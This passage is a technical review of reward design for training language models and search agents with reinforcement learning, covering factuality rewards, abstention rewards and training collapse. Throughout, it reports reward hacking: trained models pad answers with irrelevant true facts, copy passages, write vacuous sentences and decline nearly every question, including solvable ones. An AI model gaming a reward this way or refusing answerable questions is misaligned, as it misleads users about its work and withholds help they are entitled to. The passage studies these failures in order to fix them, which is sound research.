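The relevance term works because its bonus of 0.1 is worth about as much as 24 additional true claims in the example above. Its weakness is that it relies on a model's judgment of which answer is better. The untrained Llama model made that judgment during training and GPT-4o made it in the evaluation, and no human readers compared the answers. Using a different judge in the evaluation makes overfitting less likely, but both models may be biased toward the same style.

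### An all-or-nothing reward that kept the correct claims

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Tong Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) removed partial credit. Its checker, Qwen3-32B, reads the whole answer alongside retrieved documents and gives it 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. The paper calls this a binary retrieval-augmented reward and used it to train Qwen3 models with GRPO, again without giving the policy a search tool.

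The table compares it with a VeriScore reward on the 8-billion-parameter model. The error rate is the share of incorrect claims in long answers. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard are benchmarks on which a language model judges the quality of open-ended answers.

| Training | Error rate | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7 | 18.7 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.2 | 14.9 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 53.9 | 17.9 |

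In the examples that Tong Chen and colleagues show, the VeriScore model writes vaguer, more superficial text than the binary model, which keeps specific details. They also say that a model can exploit VeriScore by adding correct but irrelevant statements, which matches the padding in the Llama experiments. They describe the VeriScore reward only as the percentage of correct claims and don't mention a relevance judge. They therefore appear to have compared the binary reward with precision alone, which also lowered the win rate in the Llama experiments, and not with the repaired reward.

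The result is surprising because an all-or-nothing reward should favour brevity even more than a support rate does. In the four-claim example, the expected reward falls from 0.95 for one claim to 0.28 for all four. But that calculation assumed that every claim needs support, and this checker penalises only contradictions. If one in five unsupported claims is contradicted and the rest are neutral, the four claims have chances of 0.99, 0.97, 0.94 and 0.90 of passing, and the full answer earns 0.81 on average. A one-claim answer still earns more, at 0.99, but the difference is much smaller.

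A binary reward also removes the incentive to pad answers with safe facts. Adding ten safe facts to an answer with one mistake raises its support rate, but its binary reward is still 0. An answer without mistakes gains nothing from the extra facts either.

The third part of the explanation is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. For a reward $R$ and a penalty weight $\beta$, the best possible policy is

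$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. With a binary reward, the exponential is the same for every answer that passes. The best policy therefore writes the passing answers in the same proportions as the starting model did, and it has no reason to prefer a passing answer with one claim to a passing answer with ten. Long answers still become rarer because more of them fail. This argument also assumes that the policy can learn which answers will pass. If it can't tell whether a date is right, it can avoid the risk only by leaving the date out.

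In experiments with the penalty set to $\beta = 0.001$, the policy earned the reward by writing very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell. With $\beta = 0.003$, its answers stayed informative. Ji and colleagues used 0.001 for the medical agent whose answers shrank, so a somewhat larger penalty might have helped there, but the two rewards differ too much to be sure.

Tong Chen and colleagues also list 0.001 as the penalty for their main 8-billion-parameter run, which leaves a gap in the account. If they tested the penalty on the smaller model, whose main run used 0.003, the statements agree. Otherwise, early stopping probably explains the difference. They ended training when a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any general-ability benchmark, including AlpacaEval. The stable scores are therefore less impressive, because the researchers used them to help choose which checkpoint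 to keep. The VeriScore run lost 23% on AlpacaEval, so either it crossed the limit between two checkpoints or the rule did not apply to it.

The figures for length and detail support much of the explanation. On biography questions, the binary model wrote less, as the calculation predicts, and nearly everything it dropped was wrong. Its answers shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, with incorrect claims falling from 21.2 to 5.0 and correct claims from 8.8 to 8.6. Biographies are a favourable test, however, because more than two thirds of the original claims were incorrect. A model with few errors to remove would have to drop correct claims to shorten its answers this much.

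Tong Chen and colleagues also tested rewards that had only some of these properties:

- Turning VeriScore into 0 or 1, with a threshold of 0.5, still reduced answer quality.
- Scoring the share of claims without a contradiction led the model to add true but less relevant statements.
- Asking the same checker for a rating from 0 to 10 led the model to exploit the checker's preference for certain styles.

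Neither a binary score nor contradiction-only labels were enough alone. None of these tests used a reward that required every claim to have support, which was the problem case in the four-claim calculation, so they don't show that such a reward would also preserve detail.

### When copying is the safest way to be supported

The model can also raise its support rate by copying sentences from the passages. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that receive a question and several passages and write a long answer. The reward was the share of sentences that a checker found supported. The paper counted a sentence as copied if at least half of its words fell within exact matches of five or more words, and as *authored* otherwise.

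On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences that an untrained Qwen3.5-9B had written itself, but only 4.2% of those it had copied. Human labels on another dataset showed a similar difference, 12.2% against 1.9%. If $s_a$ and $s_c$ are the support rates of authored and copied sentences, and $\rho$ is the share of sentences that are copied, then

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

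With the ASQA figures, the average reward would be 0.85 for an answer without copied sentences and 0.96 for a fully copied one. Copying therefore raises the reward even if the model's own sentences become no more reliable.

The table shows what happened when Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward and then tried to prevent copying. A *vacuous* sentence is one that the checker accepts from the question alone, such as "The song was released" for a question about a song. The last column gives the share of ASQA's short reference answers that appear in the text.

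| Training | Reward | Words copied | Answer length | Vacuous sentences | Refusals | Reference answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 words | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 words | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with a drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 words | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| The same with a copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 words | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

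Plain GRPO led to both short answers and copying. The reward was nearly perfect, but 81% of the answers contained no sentence the model had written itself, and many of the reference answers no longer appeared in its output. The drift penalty stopped the increase in copying, but refusals more than doubled. Adding a penalty for copying reduced copying, but the model then declined most questions.

Llama-3.1-8B learned to give even less informative answers under plain GRPO. Its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its answers earned a reward of 99.8 but contained only 0.5% of the reference answers.

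Pham and colleagues argue from the formula for $\pi^*$ that no penalty weight would remove these shortcuts, because the best policy favours higher rewards at every value of $\beta$. They tested only $\beta = 0$ and $\beta = 0.04$. Their argument is stronger for a support rate than for a binary reward, because copying can raise the support rate of an answer that would already pass a binary check.

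### Credit for sentences the model wrote

Their own repair, *authored-sentence credit*, scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns nothing if it is copied, vacuous or unsupported. Otherwise, its credit depends on the checker's probability $p$ that the passages support it:

$$\phi(p) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right)$$

A probability of 0.5 earns no credit, a probability of 0.75 earns 0.58, and a probability of 1 earns full credit. Each sentence also gets its own advantage, calculated by comparing its credit with the credits of all sentences in the eight answers sampled for the question.

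This second change matters because GRPO normally gives every word in an answer the same advantage. If an answer contains a copied sentence, a vacuous one and a well-supported one that the model wrote itself, the checker accepts all three and GRPO reinforces all three. Authored-sentence credit reinforces only the last. It also removes a direct incentive for brevity. Under a support rate, deleting an unsupported sentence raises the advantage of every remaining word. Under authored-sentence credit, the deletion leaves the other sentences' credits unchanged. The token that ends the answer gets an advantage of zero.

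With this method, Qwen3.5-9B's ASQA answers grew to 81 words. The share of copied words fell to 28.6%, vacuous sentences to 10.9% and refusals to 0.2%, while the share of reference answers found stayed at 44.9%. Across four models and five datasets, errors among authored sentences fell by a median of 38%, and supported authored sentences increased by a median of 46%. Human annotators also found fewer unsupported sentences on one model and dataset, 24.8% compared with 33.2% before training.

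It is less clear whether readers prefer these answers. Two language-model judges rated them about equal to the untrained model's. Human annotators preferred them in 22 of 75 pairs, preferred the untrained model's in 12, and rated the rest as ties. Still, the judges did not prefer any other trained method's answers to the untrained model's. The average support rate was 90.6 with authored-sentence credit and 92.7 with the drift penalty alone, so choosing the method with the higher support rate would have selected worse answers.

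The copying test matches words, so a close paraphrase counts as the model's own writing. However, Pham and colleagues found fewer near-copies after training than before in 17 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. A more serious limitation is that the trained model also refuses less often when the passages don't contain the answer. In those cases, the judge preferred the untrained model's refusal.

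### Marking unreliable reasoning before answering

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces another approach, *calibration-aware generation*. The model reasons as usual but marks each step as reliable or unreliable, and bases its answer on the reliable steps. This lets it consider an uncertain fact without stating it to the user.

To create training examples, they used VeriScore to check the claims in each reasoning step and labelled the step according to the share of claims that were supported. GPT-5 then rewrote the original answer, removing or softening whatever depended on unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this raised the support rate from 67.8% to 79.8%. They fine-tuned models on the labelled reasoning and rewritten answers. In a second stage of training for smaller models, a larger model corrected the text they generated.

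Luo and colleagues also trained models with the VeriScore and binary rewards. They included the detail and relevance terms in the VeriScore reward. In the table, precision is the support rate, and F1 is F1@K with K set to the median number of supported claims on each benchmark.

| Model and training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| VeriScore reward | 60.3 | 78.0 | 65.2 |
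| Binary reward | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.8 |
| Calibration-aware, first stage | 70.8 | 73.1 | 69.1 |
| Calibration-aware, both stages | 69.7 | 76.8 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 62.9 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
| VeriScore reward | 63.0 | 80.6 | 68.0 |
| Binary reward | 62.6 | 81.0 | 68.1 |
| Calibration-aware, first stage | 70.4 | 79.0 | 71.8 |

The two rewards produced F1 scores within 0.7 points of each other on all five models in the study, so the large advantage of the binary reward did not reappear. On biographies, training with the binary reward barely changed Qwen3-8B's precision, which went from 30.7% to 29.6%. Tong Chen and colleagues had reported a rise from 23.8% to 54.2% with the same model and kind of question.

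The studies used different training questions and evaluation checkers, and researchers often tune a baseline less than their own method. The disagreement is still large enough that a team should not choose between these two rewards on published scores alone. The new comparison also doesn't test whether the VeriScore model's text was vaguer, because F1 gives a vague supported claim the same credit as a specific one.

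Calibration-aware generation had the highest F1 on every model, although VeriScore produced both the training labels and the final scores. Its answers were 56% to 63% shorter on the three Qwen models, while its reasoning was only 3% to 13% shorter. On Qwen3-14B, the answers had 61% fewer tokens but recall fell by only about 1 point, which suggests that most of the removed text was unsupported or repetitive. However, the cap on recall could hide some losses, because an answer with more than K supported claims can lose the extra ones without scoring lower.

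### Choosing a repair

The right choice depends on which fault the current reward encourages. A developer can identify that fault by extending the earlier test of shortened copies to include copies of good answers with different faults. For the question about two medicines, one copy could omit the warning signs, another could add true sentences about the medicines' history, and a third could replace the explanation with one sentence from a passage. Each copy should score lower than the original.

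| Task | Reward to try first | Fault to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Open question without a reference answer | Support rate plus a relevance or preference term | Padding, or a style that only the judge likes |
| Starting model gives detailed answers with many errors | All-or-nothing, for contradictions only, with a drift penalty | Very short answers and unnecessary refusals |
| Explanation based on supplied passages | Authored-sentence credit | Close paraphrase, and answers to questions that the passages don't cover |
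| Exact wording matters, as in a dosage instruction | Support rate plus a check for completeness | A correct quotation that omits a warning |

Calibration-aware generation is an option when a team has the resources to label reasoning steps and rewrite answers before training. It doesn't depend on finding the right reward, but its training examples contain any mistakes the checker made when labelling them.

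A reward term for detail should come last. In the Llama experiments, rewarding relevance alone gave a higher win rate than either version that rewarded both relevance and detail. If experts can list the points that an answer must contain, rewarding coverage of that list is safer than counting supported claims, because facts about the history of the medicines would earn nothing.

The all-or-nothing reward needs one more change before it can train a search agent. Tong Chen and colleagues collected the checker's documents before training, so their policy could not leave the checker without evidence. If the checker sees only what the agent retrieves, an agent that retrieves nothing can't be contradicted and earns full reward. The checker needs its own evidence, or the reward must treat an empty search record as a failure whenever the question calls for a search.

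## Preventing the agent from withholding its answer

An agent that shortens its answers may end up giving no answer at all. A small penalty for not answering can stop this, but it also makes a blind guess score at least as well as an honest "I don't know". A designer who wants the agent to admit when it doesn't know has to reward it for doing so, and that reward can teach the agent to decline every question.

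### Answer avoidance under an F1 reward

In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the Search-R1 agent and changed one part of its training at a time. To compare rewards, they trained Qwen2.5 models with PPO on either exact match or word-overlap F1. They prompted the models to search and answer without written reasoning.

The F1 runs were less stable, with sharp drops in the score. To find the cause, Xu and colleagues tracked the share of questions the agent answered and its accuracy on those questions. Overall accuracy is the product of the two. An agent that answers 95% of questions and gets 42% of those right has an overall accuracy of 40%. If it answers only half the questions and still gets 42% of those right, its overall accuracy falls to 21%. In the F1 runs, the answer rate fell with the score, while accuracy on the answered questions stayed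 fairly stable.

Xu and colleagues then subtracted 0.1 from the reward if the agent made no search and another 0.1 if it gave no answer:

$$R = F_1 - 0.1\,[\text{no search}] - 0.1\,[\text{no answer}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

| Rollout | F1 reward | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Search, correct answer | 1 | 1 |
| No search, correct answer | 1 | 0.9 |
| Search, wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
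| Search, no answer | 0 | −0.1 |
| No search, no answer | 0 | −0.2 |

The penalties stopped the collapse. The next table gives average scores over seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Training reward | Exact match, 7B | F1, 7B | Exact match, 3B | F1, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

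Xu and colleagues trained their final agent with the repaired reward and REINFORCE, an older and simpler method than PPO. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 0.442 on exact match, compared with 0.403 for their own reproduction of Search-R1. REINFORCE with plain exact match as the reward and the same prompt had already reached 0.437, so the repaired reward contributed little to this gain.

### Why a tie with wrong answers does not explain the collapse

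Xu and colleagues blame missing answers on a tie in the reward, but the tie doesn't explain why blanks became more common. A missing answer earns 0, just like a wrong one, so they argue that the policy settles on the option that takes less effort. The tie does explain why the reward doesn't discourage a blank on questions that the agent would get wrong anyway. But exact match has the same tie, and their run with exact match and the same prompt stayed stable. F1 gives the agent more reason to answer than exact match does, because a partly correct answer earns something. Under either reward, answering never earns less than leaving a blank and earns more on average.

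The stable accuracy also suggests that the agent was not withholding answers to avoid mistakes. If it had mostly withheld wrong answers, its accuracy on the questions it did answer would have risen.

Some of the missing answers may come from a broken output format. Xu and colleagues also describe answer avoidance in a run that used exact match and a prompt requiring written reasoning. In their example, the agent looks up when the first Curious George book came out and finds a passage that gives 1941. It repeats "1941" in its reasoning but never places it between the answer markers, so it submits no answer.

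A penalty for missing answers discourages both refusals and broken formats, so its success doesn't show why answers were missing. Xu and colleagues also did not test it separately from the search penalty, which may have helped. If the answer rate falls, a team should read some of the unanswered rollouts, because a loop that uses up the token limit needs a different fix from a refusal.

### When abstaining should pay

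The repaired reward still gives the agent no reason to admit that it doesn't know. If it writes "I don't know" between the answer markers, it avoids the penalty but receives a reward of 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that outcome rewards without credit for abstaining teach models to commit to an answer even when they have no good basis for one.

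Suppose instead that a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns $a$ and a wrong answer earns $-c$. If the agent's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns on average

$$p - c\,(1-p) = p\,(1+c) - c$$

Answering pays more than abstaining when this exceeds $a$, which gives

$$p > \frac{a+c}{1+c}$$

With $a = 0.2$ and $c = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.7/1.5, or about 0.47. An agent with a 40% chance of being right scores 0.10 on average by answering and 0.20 by abstaining, so it should abstain. At 60%, answering scores 0.40 on average, so it should answer.

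| Reward for abstaining, a | Penalty for a wrong answer, c | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 4.5 | 0.82 |

When abstaining earns 0, the formula reduces to $c/(1+c)$, a rule that Chow published in 1970. The right threshold depends on how much a mistake would harm the user, so it should be higher for a medicine's dose than for a singer's birthplace.

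### How a weak policy learns to abstain on everything

The formula describes an agent that already knows its chance of success on each question. Early in training, a policy may answer most questions badly and be unable to tell which ones it could learn to answer. Suppose it attempts one question eight times under the rewards above, with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. GRPO gives the correct answer an advantage of +2.18, each wrong answer −0.69 and each abstention +0.65.

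The correct answer gets the largest advantage, but the advantages of all six answers add up to −1.29 and those of the two abstentions to +1.29. On balance, the update favours abstaining. The policy then produces fewer correct answers to learn from, so its chance of being right improves more slowly. Once all eight rollouts abstain, they get the same reward and the question provides no further training signal.

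In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) showed how much the penalty matters. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school-level mathematics problems with a form of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Abstaining earned a reward of 0. Before training, 70.1% of the model's answers were correct.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | Problems declined after 100 steps |
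|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 0.65 | 3% |
| 2.9 | 0.75 | 6% |
| 9.4 | 0.90 | At least 99% (two runs) |

At a penalty of 2.9, the threshold was above the model's initial accuracy, but the model passed 0.75 accuracy within 40 steps and kept answering. At a penalty of 9.4, its accuracy reached only 0.77 to 0.80 before it stopped answering. It even declined the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training, although answering those would still have scored better than declining.

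*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how abstention spreads to such questions. The policy uses the same parameters for every question, so an update that discourages answering one question also discourages answering others. If the policy could adjust its willingness to answer separately for each question, it would decline only the hard ones.

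The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't prevent a policy from learning to withhold its answers. In Che and colleagues' analysis, if $P$ is the probability of answering, the reward's push and the penalty's pull are both multiplied by $P(1-P)$. That factor is 0.25 when the policy answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so the pull fades as the policy stops answering, which is when it is needed. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards 0 because a policy that never answers loses no reward for mistakes, so the policy appears to be improving. The proofs cover simplified models, not a standard transformer, but in experiments it took language models no more than ten updates to stop answering questions they could still solve.

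### The collapse to "Unknown" in deduction tasks

A policy can also learn to abstain on everything when the reward has no special term for abstaining. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) built two sets of deduction problems and made half the problems in each set unanswerable by removing or changing a premise. In one set, the model works out the price of a dish from a chain of comparisons with other dishes. If the chain is broken, the correct answer is "Unknown".

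According to Bottman and Oblomkov's summary of the study, GRPO with an outcome reward collapsed to always answering "Unknown" on one of the two tasks and only partly learned the other. The collapse must have been on the price task, because the other task takes yes-or-no answers. "Unknown" is the right answer to half of the price problems. Liu, Dhole and colleagues found that untrained models solved almost none of the answerable problems with more than six steps. A policy that weak gets an average reward of 0.5 for answering "Unknown" and almost nothing for attempting a solution.

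Liu, Dhole and colleagues propose a remedy, ANCHOR, which adds a correct worked solution to every group of rollouts. GRPO then has a success to reinforce even if all the policy's own attempts fail. They report that this stabilised training and improved performance on both answerable and unanswerable problems. Using ANCHOR to train a search agent would require a successful example search for every training question, perhaps from a stronger model.

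Bottman and Oblomkov recommend starting with a lenient reward and making it stricter only once the policy's current success rate exceeds the new threshold. They tested this on a logic task, where the safe option was an unproved claim rather than an abstention. With a lenient phase first, the policy gave the honest verdict at least 67% of the time in three runs. When they used the strict reward from the start, the share of honest verdicts fell to between 4% and 15% and recovered to at most 47%.

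Che and colleagues remove abstention from training. The agent answers every question and reports a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. It earns a reward for correctness plus $1-(Y-q)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An agent that is right 30% of the time earns the most by reporting 0.3. After training, the software withholds any answer whose confidence is below a threshold that the developer can change without retraining. In their experiments on question answering without search, this increased accuracy and the share of questions answered, and made the reported confidence more reliable.

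### Abstention-aware training for a search agent

*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained a search agent with a different abstention reward for each question. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a Wikipedia search tool. Another model judged its answers, which earned 1 if correct and 0 if wrong.

The first experiments used the same abstention reward for every question. In reinforcement learning from scratch, a reward of only 0.05 led the agent to decline 99.9% of questions. The formula puts the threshold at 0.05, and the same agent trained without an abstention reward answered 49.3% of questions correctly, so declining was far from the best strategy.

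GRPO's rescaling probably contributed. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts per question, and if 15 are wrong and one abstains, the abstention's advantage is +3.87 whether its reward was 0.05 or 0.5. Once abstentions dominate, a situation Che and colleagues describe, a lone answer among 15 abstentions gets +3.87 if it is right and −3.87 if it is wrong. Training therefore encourages the agent to answer only when it has more than a 50% chance of being right, whatever threshold the designer intended.

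Zhang and colleagues' method, AWA-RL, first measures how often an earlier version of the agent, trained without abstention, answers each question correctly. If that success rate is $s$, abstaining on the question earns

$$a = 1 - \max(s,\,0.05)^{\gamma}$$

The "courage" factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the reward for abstaining.

| Earlier success rate | Abstention reward, γ = 1 | Abstention reward, γ = 0.2 |
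|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Wrong answers carry no penalty here, so the threshold equals the abstention reward. If the agent's chance of success hasn't changed since it was measured, answering earns more on average than abstaining when that chance is above 50% with $\gamma = 1$, or above about 25% with $\gamma = 0.2$.

A second mechanism adjusts the reward during training by comparing the share of abstentions in each batch with the share expected from the success rates. If the agent should abstain on 20% of questions but abstains on 60%, the reward for abstaining on a question with a 50% success rate falls from 0.13 to about −0.44 at $\gamma = 0.2$. Abstaining then scores worse than a wrong answer until the abstention rate falls. Justified abstentions also lose reward, because the correction depends on the whole batch.

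The table shows averages over three benchmarks. Precision is the share of given answers that are correct. The warm-start agents first learned from 5,000 successful rollouts by a stronger model.

| Training | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, no abstention reward | 49.3% | 1.7% | 49.0% | 50.0% |
| From scratch, AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 24.6% | 29.5% | 59.1% |
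| Warm start, no abstention reward | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% | 55.9% |
| Warm start, fixed reward of 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% | 64.9% |
| Warm start, AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% | 66.2% |

With a warm start, AWA-RL reduced wrong answers by 15.7 percentage points and correct answers by 2.3 points. The fixed reward reduced wrong answers by about as much, but it reduced correct answers by 6.4 points. With the example rewards of 0.2 for abstaining and −0.5 for a mistake, the average score would rise from 0.34 without an abstention reward to 0.40 with the fixed reward and 0.43 with AWA-RL. Zhang and colleagues summarise the trade-off with the harmonic mean of precision and the share of questions answered correctly, which rose from 0.556 to 0.585.

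Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had a less predictable effect. When these questions made up 30% of the data, the agent trained from scratch declined 52.2% of the test questions, while the warm-start agent declined 1.8%.

### Abstaining after a failed search or instead of a search

AWA-RL gives a larger reward for abstaining on difficult questions, but a question can be difficult either because the index lacks the answer or because finding it takes several searches. Zhang and colleagues recognise the risk of "lazy refusal", where the agent declines to answer because that is easier than searching. Their prompt lets the agent abstain only if the search engine can't answer the question, but the abstention reward doesn't depend on whether the agent searched. A separate reward for citing the necessary documents gives the agent some reason to search.

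Whether searching raises the agent's score depends on what the agent does when a search fails. In the next table, abstaining scores 0.2 and a wrong answer scores −0.5. The agent's answers are right 95% of the time when it finds evidence and always wrong when it doesn't.

| Behaviour | Search succeeds 60% of the time | Search succeeds 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain at once | 0.20 | 0.20 |
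| Search, then always answer | 0.36 | −0.36 |
| Search, then abstain if there is no evidence | 0.64 | 0.27 |

Searching first and abstaining only after a failure is best in both columns. But an agent that searches badly and answers anyway does much worse than one that declines at once. An agent that starts training this way may learn to decline before it learns to search. Teaching it to search before this training, as Zhang and colleagues did with their warm start, reduces this risk.

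An abstention can also depend on the prompt. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes a logic problem that GPT-5.4-nano solved in full when it had to choose an answer. When the prompt also offered "Unknown", the model abandoned the derivation and chose that option. Developers can test a search agent in a similar way by rerunning the questions it declined with a prompt that requires an answer. If the agent now searches and answers correctly, it had declined too early.

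To reward only justified abstentions, the checker needs the search record as well as the final output. None of these studies tested such a rule, but it could work as follows.

| Rollout that ends in an abstention | Likely meaning | Credit for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| No search, though the question needs evidence | The agent avoided the search | None |
| The retrieved passages contain the answer | The agent missed the evidence | None |
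| The passages lack the answer, but the index has it | The queries were poor, or the agent stopped too early | Partial, so that it beats a guess |
| Several different queries, and the index lacks the answer | The abstention is justified | Full |

Developers can create examples of the last case by removing the supporting passages from the index for some training questions. Counting searches would not be enough, because the agent could make one careless query and then decline.

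## Finding out why an agent has stopped searching

An agent may search less because it can now answer reliably without the evidence, because retrieval lowers its reward, or because training has broken down. The search count looks much the same in all three cases, but only the last two need fixing. If retrieval lowers the reward, the team has to change the reward or repair the search tool. If training has broken down, the team has to go back to an earlier checkpoint and use a more stable training method.

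It makes sense to rule out a breakdown first, because a policy that writes gibberish will fail every other test too.

| Order | Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training has broken down | Read some rollouts without a search, and count the outputs in a valid format | Missing markers, rows of symbols or random fragments |
| 2 | Retrieval lowers the reward | Run the same checkpoint with search switched off, then with one search forced | The checker's score is higher without the search |
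| 3 | The model no longer needs the search | Have it answer the unsearched questions several times from memory | It is right almost every time |

The agent is skipping searches it needs if its outputs are valid, searching raises the score, and its memory is unreliable. The reward may be too weak to correct this.

### When the output format fails before retrieval does

*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) records a breakdown in detail. The paper trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO to answer HotpotQA questions from a fixed set of documents. The policy had up to three turns to choose documents to read and then answer. The reward was word-overlap F1, but any output that broke the format rules received −2. Answering without reading a document also counted as a violation, so the policy could not gain by skipping retrieval.

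| Training step | Valid outputs | Outputs with at least one document read | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.9% | 92.0% | 0.252 |
| 50 | 78.9% | 97.4% | 0.430 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 96.2% | 0.033 |
| 150 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 200 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

At step 100, nine in ten outputs were invalid, but almost all of them still included a document. Retrieval disappeared only later, when the policy wrote nothing but random fragments in several scripts. A team watching only the retrieval rate would have seen no problem at step 100.

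Dou attributes the failure to tied rewards. The run compared only two rollouts per question, and once both earned −2, GRPO had no signal to move the policy back to the correct format. By step 200, both rollouts earned −2 in every group in the log.

That explains why the policy never recovered, but not why its format began to fail. If training outputs were valid as often as test outputs, and independently of one another, about 33% of the pairs at step 50 and 17% at step 100 contained one valid and one invalid output. GRPO favoured the valid output in each of those pairs, so the reward still encouraged the correct format while the policy was losing it. Dou suspects that the policy drifted because its intermediate turns earned no reward. The training settings also included a small bonus for varied output, which may have made recovery harder once the advantages had vanished.

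The group size probably made things worse, as Dou acknowledges. If 9.5% of outputs were valid, a group of eight would contain at least one valid output 55% of the time. Dou trained each configuration only once, so it is unclear how often this breakdown would recur. When Dou also rewarded the intermediate reading turns, the same model kept reading documents and reached an F1 of 0.518.

### How good searches become less likely

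A different study offers an account of how such a breakdown can begin. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained Search-R1 agents with GRPO on four Qwen2.5 models. All four collapsed within 300 steps. The researchers trace this to *lazy likelihood displacement*, in which training fails to raise the probability of correct rollouts, or even lowers it. For a correct rollout with actions $y_0, \dots, y_T$, they measure the change as

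$$\Delta = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \left[\ln \pi_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid \cdot) - \ln \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid \cdot)\right]$$

The dot stands for everything before the action, including the question and retrieved passages. Training should make $\Delta$ positive. A value of −1 means that the policy is only 37% as likely to produce that correct rollout as it was before the update.

GRPO can make good search queries less likely because correct and incorrect rollouts often share most of their text. In one example, two rollouts used almost the same query to look up the winner of the 2015 grand final in Australia's National Rugby League. One answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and earned a reward of 1, while the other answered "North Queensland" and earned 0. GRPO penalized the whole failed rollout, including its good query, which can also make the nearly identical query in the successful rollout less likely.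 The effect is stronger when the failed rollout had a low probability under the policy, because improbable words cause larger updates.

This conflict arises more often as the agent gets better at searching. By step 140 of one run, about 60% of the incorrect rollouts began with a search that found the same documents as a correct rollout. As the correct rollouts lose probability, the policy produces more unusual text, which causes still larger updates.

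In the run that Deng and colleagues plot, the likelihood of correct rollouts was flat at first, then declined slowly from step 60 to step 120 while the reward was still rising. After that, the likelihood fell sharply and the updates grew out of control. The search count gave little warning, since in two runs with 3-billion-parameter models the share of valid searches stayed nearly constant while entropy rose. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next words. Both likelihood and entropy are therefore worth logging during training.

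To test their explanation, the researchers added a penalty that applies when an update makes an action less likely and the rollout's advantage is not negative. In one comparison, a penalty weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse only from about step 200 to step 220. A weight of 0.2 prevented it for at least 500 steps. The table gives average exact match on seven benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | With the penalty | With a weaker penalty on answer words |
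|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | 0.312 | 0.360 | 0.440 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.441 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 0.350 | 0.480 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.396 | 0.483 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Base | 0.212 | 0.374 | 0.427 |

The experiment supports their account, because protecting the likelihood of good rollouts kept training stable. It doesn't rule out other causes, because the penalty also limits updates in general. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model might have had some of the same effect.

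### Agents that settle on one search or none

A low search count can persist even when training is stable, as it did with two of these models. Under plain GRPO, Qwen2.5-3B-Base made exactly one search per question, while Llama-3.2-3B-Base stopped using the search tool and answered from its own reasoning. With the penalty, training was stable and the Llama agent learned to search, but both agents made only one search per question, which is too few for many questions that require several facts.

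The Qwen agent averaged more than two searches only when Deng and colleagues relaxed the penalty on the words of the final answer, which made it easier for training to discourage early answers. They gradually restored the full penalty as the average number of searches approached two. Their method therefore includes a target number of searches, so the result doesn't show that the agent would have learned to search more on its own. It probably stopped early because GRPO can't learn the value of a second search if every rollout in the group makes only one.

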